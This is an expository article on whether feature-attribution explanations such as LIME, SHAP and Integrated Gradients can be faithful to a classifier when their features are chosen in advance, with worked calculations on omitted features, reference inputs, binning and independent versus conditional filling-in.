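# Can explanations built on features chosen in advance be faithful to a classifier?

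## How feature attributions work and what faithfulness means

A feature attribution explains one output of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes such as "spam" or "high credit risk". It lists features of the input, such as words, patches of an image or an applicant's age, and gives each a number for how far it pushed the classifier's score up or down. Researchers turned to such lists because the most accurate classifiers, especially neural networks, carry out so many arithmetic steps that nobody can tell from the program itself why it produced an output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) give two typical uses in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*: a clinician checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer looks for the misleading cue behind a wrong prediction.

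Many of these methods use a list of features chosen before anyone examines how the classifier behaves. They then query the classifier only to score those features. If the classifier relies on something that isn't on the list, the explanation may miss it or credit its influence to a listed feature. Whether such an explanation can still be faithful depends partly on how the scores are computed.

### Inputs, explanation features and the meaning of "off"

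A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a score f(x) for a class, usually a probability. A classifier that distinguishes a thousand kinds of object returns a thousand scores, and an attribution explains one of them at a time.

The input x is the data the classifier computes on. For a colour photograph, this is three numbers per pixel. For a sentence, it is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which a neural network converts into long strings of numbers. For a loan application, it is the columns of a table, which a person can often read directly. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the method LIME, distinguished these inputs from an "interpretable representation". For text, this representation recorded which words were present. For images, it recorded which superpixels were present, where a superpixel is a group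 of neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Such units are the explanation features, whose influence the explanation reports.

The software often picks the features. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, observe that many explanation tools use generic recipes: split the text at its spaces, let an algorithm cut the image into superpixels, or divide a numerical column into ranges that each hold an equal share of the data. This is defensible, because a good set of features depends on the audience, the task and sometimes the single case, and nobody can craft one by hand for every prediction. But none of these recipes takes the classifier into account. As of 2020, Sokol and Flach knew of no method that drew the ranges of a table column to match the classifier's own decisions.

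Besides a list of features, an attribution method needs a rule for altering the input, because measuring a word's influence requires the score without that word. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) represents this rule as a mapping hₓ, which takes a row of ones and zeros, one per explanation feature, and returns an input that the classifier can process. A row of all ones returns the original input x. A zero marks a feature as "off", and whoever writes the mapping has to decide what "off" means.

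Removing a word from a text is easy, since most text classifiers accept sentences of any length. A region removed from an image has to be filled with something. The usual LIME software paints a switched-off superpixel in its own mean colour, but Sokol and Flach show that this can remove very little information. A neural network gave one of their photographs a probability of 83% for "Eskimo dog". After they painted every region but one in its mean colour, the probability was still 77%. When they used black instead, it fell to 9%. The mean colours had preserved enough edges for the network to recognise the dog, so with this method a region may get a small attribution merely because painting over it removes little information.

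Tables also need a stand-in. Suppose the explained case has the value 6.5 in one column, and the software has divided that column into "below 5", "5 to 7" and "7 or more". The feature is on when the value lies between 5 and 7 and off otherwise, so 2 and 40 count as the same, as do 5.1 and 6.9. To build an altered input from a zero, meaning the feature is off, the software picks one of the other ranges at random, then draws a number from it.

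The reference input consists of the values that stand in for "absent" features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common choices: all zeros, the average of the data, random draws from the training set, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of the photograph. Neither the classifier nor the input determines which to use. Lundberg and Lee note that, in one method they analyse, the user chooses the reference value, which is meant to represent a typical, uninformative background. But a black patch is informative to a classifier that has learned to tell night from day.

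Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found simulated removal in 26 methods, including LIME and SHAP. They describe each method by three choices, all of which require an existing list of features: how it removes features, which behaviour of the classifier it studies (such as the score for one input or the error over a dataset), and how it summarizes the results as one number per feature.

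### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs no access to the classifier's insides, only the ability to submit inputs and read off scores. The idea is to imitate the classifier near one input with a model simple enough to read. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, set out the image version as the software runs it by default:

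1. Choose the units. An algorithm called quickshift groups pixels by colour and position, which typically cuts an image into about a hundred superpixels.
2. Switch them on and off at random. For each of 1,000 altered images, a fair coin flip per superpixel determines whether it stays visible or takes its mean colour.
3. Query the classifier on all 1,000 images and record the scores.
4. Fit a weighted linear model, the surrogate, that predicts those scores from the pattern of ones and zeros.

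The surrogate has the form

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where zⱼ is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The software picks the coefficients that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · [f(hₓ(z)) − g(z)]² + λ Σ wⱼ²

The term in square brackets is the difference between the classifier's score for an altered image and the surrogate's prediction. The proximity weight π(z) makes altered images that resemble the original count more. The last term penalizes large coefficients and has little effect at these sample sizes. Each coefficient wⱼ is the attribution of its superpixel, and the user normally sees the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

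The proximity weight depends only on how many superpixels are hidden. With the default settings, an image with half its superpixels hidden counts about half as much as the original, and one with nine tenths hidden counts about 2% as much. Garreau and Mardaoui also work out what a coefficient means in the limit where all altered images have equal weight. With many samples, wⱼ is then the average score when superpixel j is visible minus the average score when it is hidden, with the other superpixels shown or hidden at random in both cases. The attribution for one photograph therefore summarises the classifier's response to hundreds of altered versions of it.

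The name covers methods with different settings. Ribeiro and colleagues limited the surrogate to a small number K of words or superpixels, so that people could understand the result. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, used black as the reference colour and dropped the penalty on large coefficients. They also argue that segmentation, the division of the image into regions, is part of the explanation method rather than neutral preparation, because a different division gives a different regression problem with different variables.

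A linear surrogate may imitate the classifier badly. Telnoff and colleagues measure its local fit by R², which is the share of the variation in the classifier's scores across the altered inputs that the surrogate reproduces. A value near 1 means that the surrogate tracks the classifier closely, and a value near 0 means that its coefficients explain almost none of the variation in the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues had already suggested showing users such an estimate alongside the explanation. The estimate is a useful warning, but it compares the surrogate and the classifier only on inputs that the on/off switches can produce. Anything the switches leave untouched is the same in every altered input, so it can't lower the measured fit.

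### Shapley values and SHAP

The other main route starts from a problem in game theory. Several players earn a payoff together, and one wants to divide it fairly. Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. In explanation work the players are the features and the payoff is the classifier's score. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are on. With d features in all, the attribution of feature i is

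φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i joins the features in S. The first bracket is a weight, where |S| is the number of features in S and the exclamation mark denotes a factorial. It equals the probability that, if all d features arrived in random order, exactly the members of S would come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that a feature makes on arrival, over all possible orders of arrival.

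Suppose a classifier scores how favourable a review is, and the review reads "not bad". The classifier gives 0.5 to an empty text, 0.4 to "not" alone, 0.1 to "bad" alone and 0.7 to both together. Adding "not" first lowers the score by 0.1, and then adding "bad" raises it by 0.3. Adding "bad" first lowers the score by 0.4, and then adding "not" raises it by 0.6. Averaging each word's effect over the two orders gives "not" an attribution of 0.25 and "bad" one of −0.05. The attribution for "bad" is slightly negative, even though deleting the word from the review would lower the score by 0.3, because the average includes the effect of "bad" without "not", which does not occur in the review.

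The two attributions add up to 0.2, which is the score of 0.7 minus the starting point of 0.5. This always holds. Along any single order of arrival the changes lead step by step from the score with everything off to the score with everything on, so they sum to that difference, and so does their average:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − v(∅)

The term v(∅), the score with every feature off, is the baseline or base value. The attributions and the baseline add up to the classifier's score on the original input. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) points out that this lets a reader rebuild the classifier's decision from the attributions. But the sum is correct for any list of features, sensible or not, as long as switching them all on returns the original input. The explanation can therefore look complete even when an important feature is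 missing from the list.

Lundberg and Lee built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this formula. They define v(S) as the expected score given only the features in S, so the baseline is the average score over the data. For a loan applicant, the attributions then add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average applicant's score. Computing this expectation correctly requires knowing how the features vary together, but the software usually fills in the unknown features with values from other cases, as if the features were independent. Sarpong and Commey stress that the two calculations agree in general only when the features are independent.

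SHAP is based on Lundberg and Lee's theorem that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: they sum to the classifier's score, they give zero to a feature that is missing from the input, and they never lower a feature's attribution when the classifier changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. However, the theorem holds "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning that the features and the meaning of "off" have already been fixed. It guarantees a unique division of credit among the chosen features but doesn't determine which features to choose.

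Exact computation needs a score for every subset of features. Fifteen features have 32,768 subsets, and twenty have more than a million. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, Kernel SHAP, runs the same kind of regression as LIME with different weights. LIME gives more weight to nearly intact inputs, while Kernel SHAP gives more weight to both nearly intact and nearly empty inputs, and treats the two equally. With four features, a pattern with one or three of them on gets a weight of 1/4, and a pattern with two on gets 1/8. The untouched input and the fully switched-off one get infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on both. LIME's weights are a rule of thumb, and with them the coefficients generally do not sum to the score minus the baseline.

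An example from Sarpong and Commey shows how much the reference input matters, even when the classifier, the input and the attribution formula stay the same. Suppose the classifier multiplies two numbers, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, and we want to explain its output at (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, each feature gets 1/2, because the product stays 0 if only one of them changes to 1. With (1, 0) as the reference, the first feature is already 1, so the second gets all the credit.

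Gradient methods work directly on the raw inputs. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ states how fast the score changes as one nudges input number i, and a map of these values over all the pixels is called a saliency map. A variant multiplies each gradient by the input value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input x′ to x and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

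(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

These attributions again sum to f(x) − f(x′). They can be computed without drawing regions first, but people can't read a separate number for every pixel. A method called XRAI therefore adds up the pixel attributions within segmented regions, so the final explanation is still a list of regions. Sarpong and Commey conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". This applies to gradient methods too, since Integrated Gradients needs a reference input just as SHAP does.

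### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the classifier's behaviour on the input explained, which is roughly how Shanklin and colleagues define the term. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, refer instead to the "true reasoning process" behind the prediction. This is more ambitious and harder to define precisely, since two programs can compute the same scores by different steps. They contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations could produce fluent reasons for a classifier's outputs that have no connection to how the classifier arrived at them.

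In their example of the danger, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's computation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because an implausible one would at least have put the judge on guard.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that one cannot test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because people who knew the classifier well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with reasons that human annotators marked as correct has the same problem, since it measures agreement with what the classifier should have used. They also reject testing whether people make better decisions with the explanation. A system could highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when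 it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the classifier when content words were highlighted, and their decisions would improve even though the highlights did not reflect how it reached its predictions. This warning is especially relevant to features chosen in advance. People pick words, regions and age bands because they make sense to people, so explanations built on them tend to look plausible whether or not they are faithful.

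Jacovi and Goldberg think it is hopeless to demand complete faithfulness. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information by definition and must disagree with the classifier on some input. Critics can always find such an input, and Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers routinely refuted methods this way. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for sorting film reviews but not for answering questions, or reliable in one region of the input space but not in another. Ribeiro and colleagues had made much the same concession in 2016. They wrote that complete faithfulness is often impossible short of a full description of the classifier, and settled for faithfulness near one input.

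The graded view seems right. Every readable list omits something, so an omission does not by itself disqualify an explanation. A fixed list should be judged by how much of the score the omitted feature accounts for, and by whether the list misleadingly credits its influence to the features it includes. This requires a scale for faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg left as a challenge to the field. Shanklin and colleagues show that the measures researchers have since used can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

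In a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called the requirement of faithfulness itself "vague and incomplete". They considered systems in which one part selects some words of a text and a second part classifies the text from those words alone. By the accepted standard, the selected words are a faithful explanation because the second part received nothing else. But the first part might select words near the beginning for one class and near the end for the other, and the second part might classify by position and ignore what the words mean. A reader who sees the selected words will assume that their meaning mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore require that an explanation also match what people take it to claim. A reader of an attribution list may similarly assume that everything that mattered has an entry, which is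 an assumption about the list rather than any number on it.

### Three ways a fixed list can fail

The list of features may leave out what influences the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this problem when they introduced LIME, using the example of a classifier that labels photographs "retro" if they have a sepia tint. The tint covers the whole picture, so a statement about which superpixels are present or absent cannot express what the classifier responds to, however small the superpixels are.

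The feature a classifier relies on may also be on the list only as part of a larger feature. For example, a classifier sorts a company's scanned paperwork into invoices, budgets and forms, and many pages carry a small printed identification code that reveals the type. Telnoff and colleagues describe how a superpixel algorithm can join such a code to the blank paper around it, because the algorithm groups pixels only by colour and position. Switching that region off hides both the code and a stretch of margin, so they share a single attribution, and someone looking at the highlighted patch can't tell that the classifier relied on the code.

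A list of features chosen in advance can also include the right feature but describe it too coarsely. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a bank's classifier turns down a loan applicant, Ann, who is 30, and the bank wants to know whether her age counted against her. Thirty is unusually young among the bank's applicants, and when the explanation uses her exact age, age comes out as important. The bank then keeps the same classifier but reports age in two bands, "below 50" and "50 and above". Ann falls into the band that holds most of the applicants, so her age looks typical and its attribution shrinks.

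## Where the influence of an omitted feature goes: worked calculations

One can trace an omitted feature's influence exactly in a classifier small enough to compute by hand. Let its score be

f(a, b, h) = a + b + 4h

where each input is 0 or 1. The case to explain is (1, 1, 1), which scores 6, and the list of explanation features contains a and b but not h. Since h supplies 4 of the 6 points, a faithful ranking would put it first. Without an entry of its own, its influence has to turn up somewhere else, and where depends on what happens to h while the software switches a and b on and off.

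### When h stays fixed or moves with a listed feature

Suppose first that h keeps its actual value of 1 in every altered input, as a sepia tint does when LIME hides superpixels. Turning a or b off sets it to 0. The score is 4 with both off, 5 with only one on and 6 with both on. Each feature adds 1 point regardless of the order in which they are turned on, so a and b get attributions of 1 each, and the baseline is 4. These three numbers add up to 6, the score with both on, and all of h's influence is in the baseline.

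The usual checks miss this. LIME's surrogate would be 4 + z₁ + z₂, which reproduces all four scores exactly, giving a local fit of R² = 1. Someone who saw only the two coefficients would conclude that a and b matter equally and that nothing else does. The only clue is that the baseline changes from case to case. For (1, 1, 0), which scores 2, the attributions are again 1 and 1, but the baseline is 0. A reader who compared the two baselines could tell that something unlisted was affecting the score, but a display of the largest coefficients leaves the baseline out.

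The influence of h separates cleanly from that of the other inputs only because f adds h to them. If the score were a + b + 4ah, h would count only when a was present. As long as h stayed at 1, the classifier would behave like 5a + b, and the explanation would assign 5 to a. This is correct in that switching a off would lower the score by 5 points, but 4 of those points also depend on h, which the explanation cannot express.

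Suppose that the entry for a also covers h, like the superpixel that joined a printed identification code to the blank paper around it. Switching a off then also sets h to 0. The score is 0 with both entries off, 5 with only the entry for a on, 1 with only b on and 6 with both on. The entry for a therefore gets 5, b gets 1 and the baseline is 0. The sum and the surrogate's fit are both right again. The value 5 is correct for a and h together, and misleads only a reader who takes it to be the effect of a alone, which is 1.

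An omitted feature can also span two entries. Suppose the border between two regions runs through the printed code. Hiding either region then makes the code unreadable, so h is on only when a and b both are. The four scores become 0, 1, 1 and 6, and each region gets 3. A linear surrogate can no longer match the scores exactly, and with equal weight on the four patterns, R² drops to about 0.82. In this case, someone checking the local fit would get at least some warning.

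### When the software fills in h from data

The software may instead treat h as unknown and fill it in from data, which makes the answer depend on how the inputs vary together. Suppose a and b are independent and each is 1 half the time. Suppose also that h is 1 in 90% of the cases where a = 1 and in 10% of the cases where a = 0, so h is 1 half the time.

Let v(S) be the average score over cases that agree with the known values in S. Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, call this the expected prediction. Here it comes to:

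- v(∅) = 0.5 + 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 3
- v({a}) = 1 + 0.5 + 4 × 0.9 = 5.1
- v({b}) = 0.5 + 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.5
- v({a, b}) = 1 + 1 + 4 × 0.9 = 5.6

Learning that a = 1 raises the expected score by 2.1, whether or not b is known. Learning that b = 1 raises it by 0.5, so the Shapley values are 2.1 for a and 0.5 for b. Of a's 2.1, 0.5 comes from its own term in the formula, since a is 1 and its average is 0.5. The remaining 1.6 comes from h, which adds 4 points when it equals 1, because learning that a = 1 raises the chance that h = 1 from 0.5 to 0.9.

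The baseline of 3 and the two attributions now add up to 5.6, 0.4 short of the score of 6. Even with a and b both on, the software still draws h from the data and gets a 1 only 90% of the time. Switching on every listed feature therefore no longer always restores the original input, which was the condition for the sum to equal the score.

The software could also draw h independently of a. Then h averages 0.5 throughout, a and b get 0.5 each, and the total falls 2 points short.

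| What happens to h | a | b | Baseline | Total (actual score 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Switches on and off with a | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Drawn from cases that match a | 2.1 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.6 |
| Drawn without regard to a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |

The shortfall would be a useful warning, but software can easily hide it. Suppose the software uses the real score of 6 whenever a and b are both on, and draws h only for the other patterns. The missing points then go to whichever feature is added last, so averaged over the two orders, a and b each get half. In the last row of the table, both attributions would rise from 0.5 to 1.5. The total would be right again, but b would get a full point of credit for h, which it has no connection with.

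### Independent or conditional filling-in

The last two rows of the table correspond to two rules that researchers have argued over for years. The choice between them affects listed features as well, because v(S) needs values for every feature outside S. Write x_S for the known values and X_R for the rest, which the software has to fill in:

- Independent filling-in: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]
- Conditional filling-in: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

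The first rule draws the unknown values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known ones. The second draws them only from cases that share the known values. The first is called interventional, marginal or off-manifold, and the second observational, conditional or on-manifold.

With h on the list, independent filling-in assigns 0.5 to a, 0.5 to b and 2 to h. Each value is the input's coefficient times its distance from its average. Conditional filling-in assigns 1.1 to a, 0.5 to b and 1.4 to h. Both sets add up to 3, which is the score of 6 minus the baseline of 3. Even with a complete list, conditional filling-in moves 0.6 points from h to a, because a carries information about h.

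Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the independent rule, which SHAP uses only as an approximation to the conditional one, is the right definition, and that other researchers' attempts to "improve" it were a mistake. In their simplest example, two binary features always have the same value, and the classifier returns the first and ignores the second. At (1, 1) the conditional rule splits the credit equally between them, because knowing the second feature reveals the first and so changes the expected score. The independent rule gives the second feature zero. The conditional rule can go wrong in the same way in the running example. If the classifier were b + 4h, which does not depend on a, the conditional rule with h off the list would still attribute 1.6 to a.

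Janzing and colleagues defend the independent rule with a causal argument that separates a person's real characteristics from the numbers typed into the program. Explaining the program's output means asking how it would change if one set an input to some value, and the inputs cause the output however the things they describe are related. Typing a different age doesn't change the income field, so the other inputs should keep their usual joint distribution. This calculation doesn't require a theory of how age and income affect each other in the world.

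They also ran experiments with linear models, on simulated data and on smartphone motion data, and compared both rules with the attribution they took as correct, which was the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. The independent rule came closer, but for a linear model it yields exactly that attribution. The experiments therefore show how far the conditional rule departs from the independent one, but can't show which is right.

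The best argument against the independent rule is that it gives the classifier inputs that make no sense. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where the rule may combine "never married" with "husband". Such an input is off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike anything in the training data, so training has not shaped how the classifier responds to it. In the running example, the independent rule pairs a = 1 with h = 0 half the time, although only a tenth of real cases with a = 1 have h = 0.

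Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often explanations were wrong in a case with a known answer. They generated data with 20 features that normally agree up to some noise, then added 1% of outliers in which the first five features disagree with the other fifteen. An outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly. An explanation counted as correct if those five features got the five largest attributions. With the independent rule, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while the conditional rule made far fewer errors. The independent rule splices together values from different cases, which breaks the agreement between features and so creates new outliers. However, the answer key describes how Frye and colleagues made the data, and a detector can be perfectly accurate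 and still use the features in some other way.

Their second argument concerns classifiers that agree on all real data. Suppose h always equals a. Then a + b + 4h, 5a + b and b + 5h give the same score in every case that can occur. The independent rule attributes 0.5, 2.5 and 0 to a, respectively. The conditional rule attributes 1.25 to a and 1.25 to h in all three. Which answer is better depends on whether "the classifier's behaviour" includes its responses to inputs that never arise.

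This matters when someone has a motive to hide what a classifier relies on. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The second network made the same predictions as the first on 98.5% of the data, yet under the independent rule the attribution for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. The conditional rule gave similar explanations for the two networks. The second network may no longer use the sex column, but other columns can stand in for it, so a regulator would be wrong to take the zero as evidence that the network treats men and women alike.

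Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither rule is right in general. They recommend the independent rule for explaining a loan refusal, because the applicant wants to know what the bank's model does with the application. They fitted a model to peer-to-peer loans, ranked each applicant's features under both rules, and set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the independent ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because the model was linear in the log odds and the independent rule ranks features by exactly the change that the test then makes. The test still shows that applicants who followed the conditional ranking would try to change features that affect the bank's score less, or not at all.

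In their other case, a search for genes, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than independent ones did, because they also credited genes the model had dropped. A biologist wants this, because the model is only a way to learn about the disease. But Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit by fitting a model that spreads weight over correlated genes and then using the independent rule. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

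Chen and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which the list to be explained includes a feature that the model never saw. They trained a mortality model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, then added body mass index to the list. The conditional rule gave body mass index credit and reduced the shares of the other features. This credit belonged to inputs that were also on the list, whereas in the running example a listed feature takes credit that belongs to an unlisted one. Chen and colleagues point out that this could help detect bias by showing whether a model depends indirectly on a characteristic that its builders left out, although a simple correlation analysis could do the same.

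On a third view, the answer depends on what causes what. According to *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), the right attributions are the same as the independent ones if two features are correlated because of a hidden common cause, but can differ if one feature causes the other. Suppose h is off the list and a causes h, as smoking causes lung damage. Then a's extra 1.6 points are a real indirect effect of a. If a and h only share a cause, changing a would not change h, and a should be credited with only 0.5. The data in the example are the same in both cases, so the causal knowledge has to come from elsewhere.

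Computational difficulty has helped decide which rule is used in practice. Khosravi and colleagues prove that computing the expected prediction exactly is NP-hard even for logistic regression with a very simple model of the data, so in general no fast exact method is likely to exist. A common shortcut is to plug in each column's average, but in the running example this would give 3.5 for v({a}) instead of the correct 5.1. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, use the independent rule by default. Users may not notice the difference between the rules. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues tested eight versions of Shapley values, including both rules, on 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. None of the versions made their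 decisions more accurate, though explanations made them more confident.

If faithfulness means accuracy about the classifier, the case for the independent rule is stronger for features on the list, at least where the classifier behaves sensibly on the spliced inputs. Chen and colleagues also think this rule suits most uses of explanation. But it doesn't recover the influence of an omitted feature. When h is off the list, the independent rule leaves h's influence out of the attributions, which creates a gap of 2 points between their total and the actual score. The conditional rule adds most of that influence to a's attribution and leaves a gap of only 0.4. The larger gap is preferable because it shows that something is missing, whereas the 1.6 points added to a's attribution can't be distinguished from a's own influence.

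### How coarse bins erase a listed feature

A feature can also disappear from an explanation even when it is on the list. This happens in LIME's default version for tables, whose explanation features are ranges of values, or bins. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) calculated its coefficients for a large number of altered inputs. LIME divides each column into p bins, four by default. To make each altered input, it picks a bin at random in every column, possibly the one containing the case's own value, and draws a number from a bell curve cut off at that bin's edges.

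If the proximity weight falls only slowly as columns leave their original bins (a wide kernel), all altered inputs count about equally, and the coefficient of column j approaches

wⱼ = p/(p − 1) × (mean score with column j in the case's own bin − overall mean score)

The case's own bin has weight 1/p in the overall mean, and the factor p/(p − 1) corrects for that. So the coefficient is the mean score inside the bin minus the mean score outside it.

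Suppose a classifier's score is 10x, where x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the range is cut into three equal bins. The mean scores in the bins are about −6.7, 0 and 6.7, and the overall mean is 0. A case at x = 0.3 lies in the middle bin, so its coefficient is 3/2 × (0 − 0) = 0. A case at x = 0.9 lies in the top bin, so its coefficient is 3/2 × (6.7 − 0), or about 10. The slope is 10 at both points and x is the classifier's only input, yet the explanation gives x no influence in the first case. This happens because the low and high scores within the middle bin cancel, so knowing that a case is in that bin doesn't change its expected score.

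The zero comes from the binning alone. A Shapley value for x, measured against the average case, would be 3 at x = 0.3 and 9 at x = 0.9. For the same classifier at x = 0.3, the coefficient is 10 with two bins, 0 with three, 3.3 with four and 5 with five. It settles towards 3 only as the bins become very narrow.

Two cases that share a bin in every column get the same explanation, apart from random variation in the sampling. The software draws a fresh number even for a column that stays in its own bin, so the altered inputs don't depend on the case's exact values. In effect, the position of x within its bin is an omitted feature. The classifier gives −3 at x = −0.3 and 3 at x = 0.3, but the coefficient is 0 at both. Between x = 0.3 and x = 0.35 the score rises by only half a point, but the coefficient jumps from 0 to 10 because the case crosses into the top bin. Garreau and von Luxburg observe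 that a surrogate shared by a whole box of inputs can't match the classifier's score at every input in the box unless the classifier is constant there.

They demonstrated the cancellation on a linear model with ten inputs, each spread evenly between −10 and 10. For a case near the centre, four bins per column gave clearly non-zero coefficients. With five bins, all ten coefficients were close to zero, both in the theory and in 100 runs of the software. In *Explaining the Explainer*, an earlier analysis of a simplified version of LIME, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) had found that changing the kernel width could also make an important feature vanish from the explanation. In the default version, the width doesn't affect the coefficients for a linear model, but changing it reversed the sign of a coefficient for a non-linear model trained on wine data.

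The default of four bins leaves no middle bin, so in an evenly spread column no bin's average matches the overall average. But a bin's average can match it in a skewed column, and incomes and debts are usually skewed. If the draws from the four bins average 1, 2, 4 and 9, the overall average is 4, and when the classifier is linear, the explanation gives every case in the third bin a coefficient of zero for that column.

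LIME retains some good properties despite binning. For a linear classifier, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that each coefficient is proportional to the classifier's true slope in that column. They also prove that a column the classifier doesn't use gets a coefficient of zero, even if it is correlated with one the classifier uses, because the software draws the columns independently. Unlike the conditional rule, LIME therefore attributes no influence to such a column. But the constant of proportionality depends on the column and the bin, and it can be zero or negative, so a zero coefficient can mean either that the classifier doesn't use the column or that the case falls in a bin where the constant is zero. Comparing two columns' coefficients also doesn't reliably show which slope is steeper.

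In the single-column example, the surrogate's fit would expose the problem, since at x = 0.3 it explains none of the variation in the scores. With many columns, the fit is measured over all of them together, so one erased column may barely lower it. A more reliable remedy is to turn off the binning. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that, without bins, LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear model as the number of altered inputs grows, provided that the features are independent and normally distributed. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) turned off LIME's binning for the main comparison in an experiment on binning age, because LIME would otherwise have binned the ages itself. Without bins, however, the explanation is harder to read, because the user gets a slope for each column instead of ranges that show which values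 of a feature matter.

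## What has been proved about attributions in general

Most of the distortions in the worked calculations arose because the list omitted a feature or because a bin hid a feature's exact value. Attributions can also mislead when the list includes every input with its exact value. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a user of SHAP or Integrated Gradients may learn nothing about how the classifier responds to small changes in the input.

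### Attributions that add up but give no local information

Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions always sum to the score minus the baseline, as Shapley values do. It is linear if, when features don't interact and the score is a sum of separate terms, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own term were the whole classifier. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that people commonly consider such methods more reliable than simpler ones.

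The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature must take a continuous range of values around the case, with some reference inputs outside the small neighbourhood that the user asks about. Second, the class of classifiers must be rich enough that, however the score behaves inside the neighbourhood, some classifier in the class behaves the same way there and continues outside it as a piecewise linear function. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second assumption.

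Suppose a user wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score, and answers yes or no with a rule that uses only the attributions and possibly a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the rule's chance of being right on the classifier where it does worst, first among classifiers for which the true answer is yes, then among those for which it is no. They prove that these two chances add up to at most 1. A coin toss that ignores the classifier already reaches that limit with 1/2 and 1/2, as does always answering yes, with 1 and 0, so by this measure the attributions are no better than random guessing.

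A classifier whose only input is income shows how the proof works. An applicant earns $50,000 and scores 0.6, and the reference input is an applicant who earns $20,000. Completeness forces the attribution of income to equal the applicant's score minus the reference score. Suppose one curve passes through 0.4 at $20,000 and is rising as it passes through 0.6 at $50,000. A second curve passes through the same two points, but it climbs to 0.7 at $40,000 and is falling at $50,000. Income gets an attribution of 0.2 under both curves, so no rule based on the attribution can distinguish them. If the first curve stays the same between $45,000 and $55,000 but bends elsewhere to pass through 0.9 at $20,000, the attribution becomes −0.3, although nothing has changed near the applicant.

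With many reference inputs, the average score over them replaces the score at $20,000, and changing the slope of a straight segment of the curve outside the neighbourhood can give that average any value. The argument extends to several features by linearity, because one can draw a curve for each feature and add the curves. So for any local behaviour and any attribution, some classifier has both.

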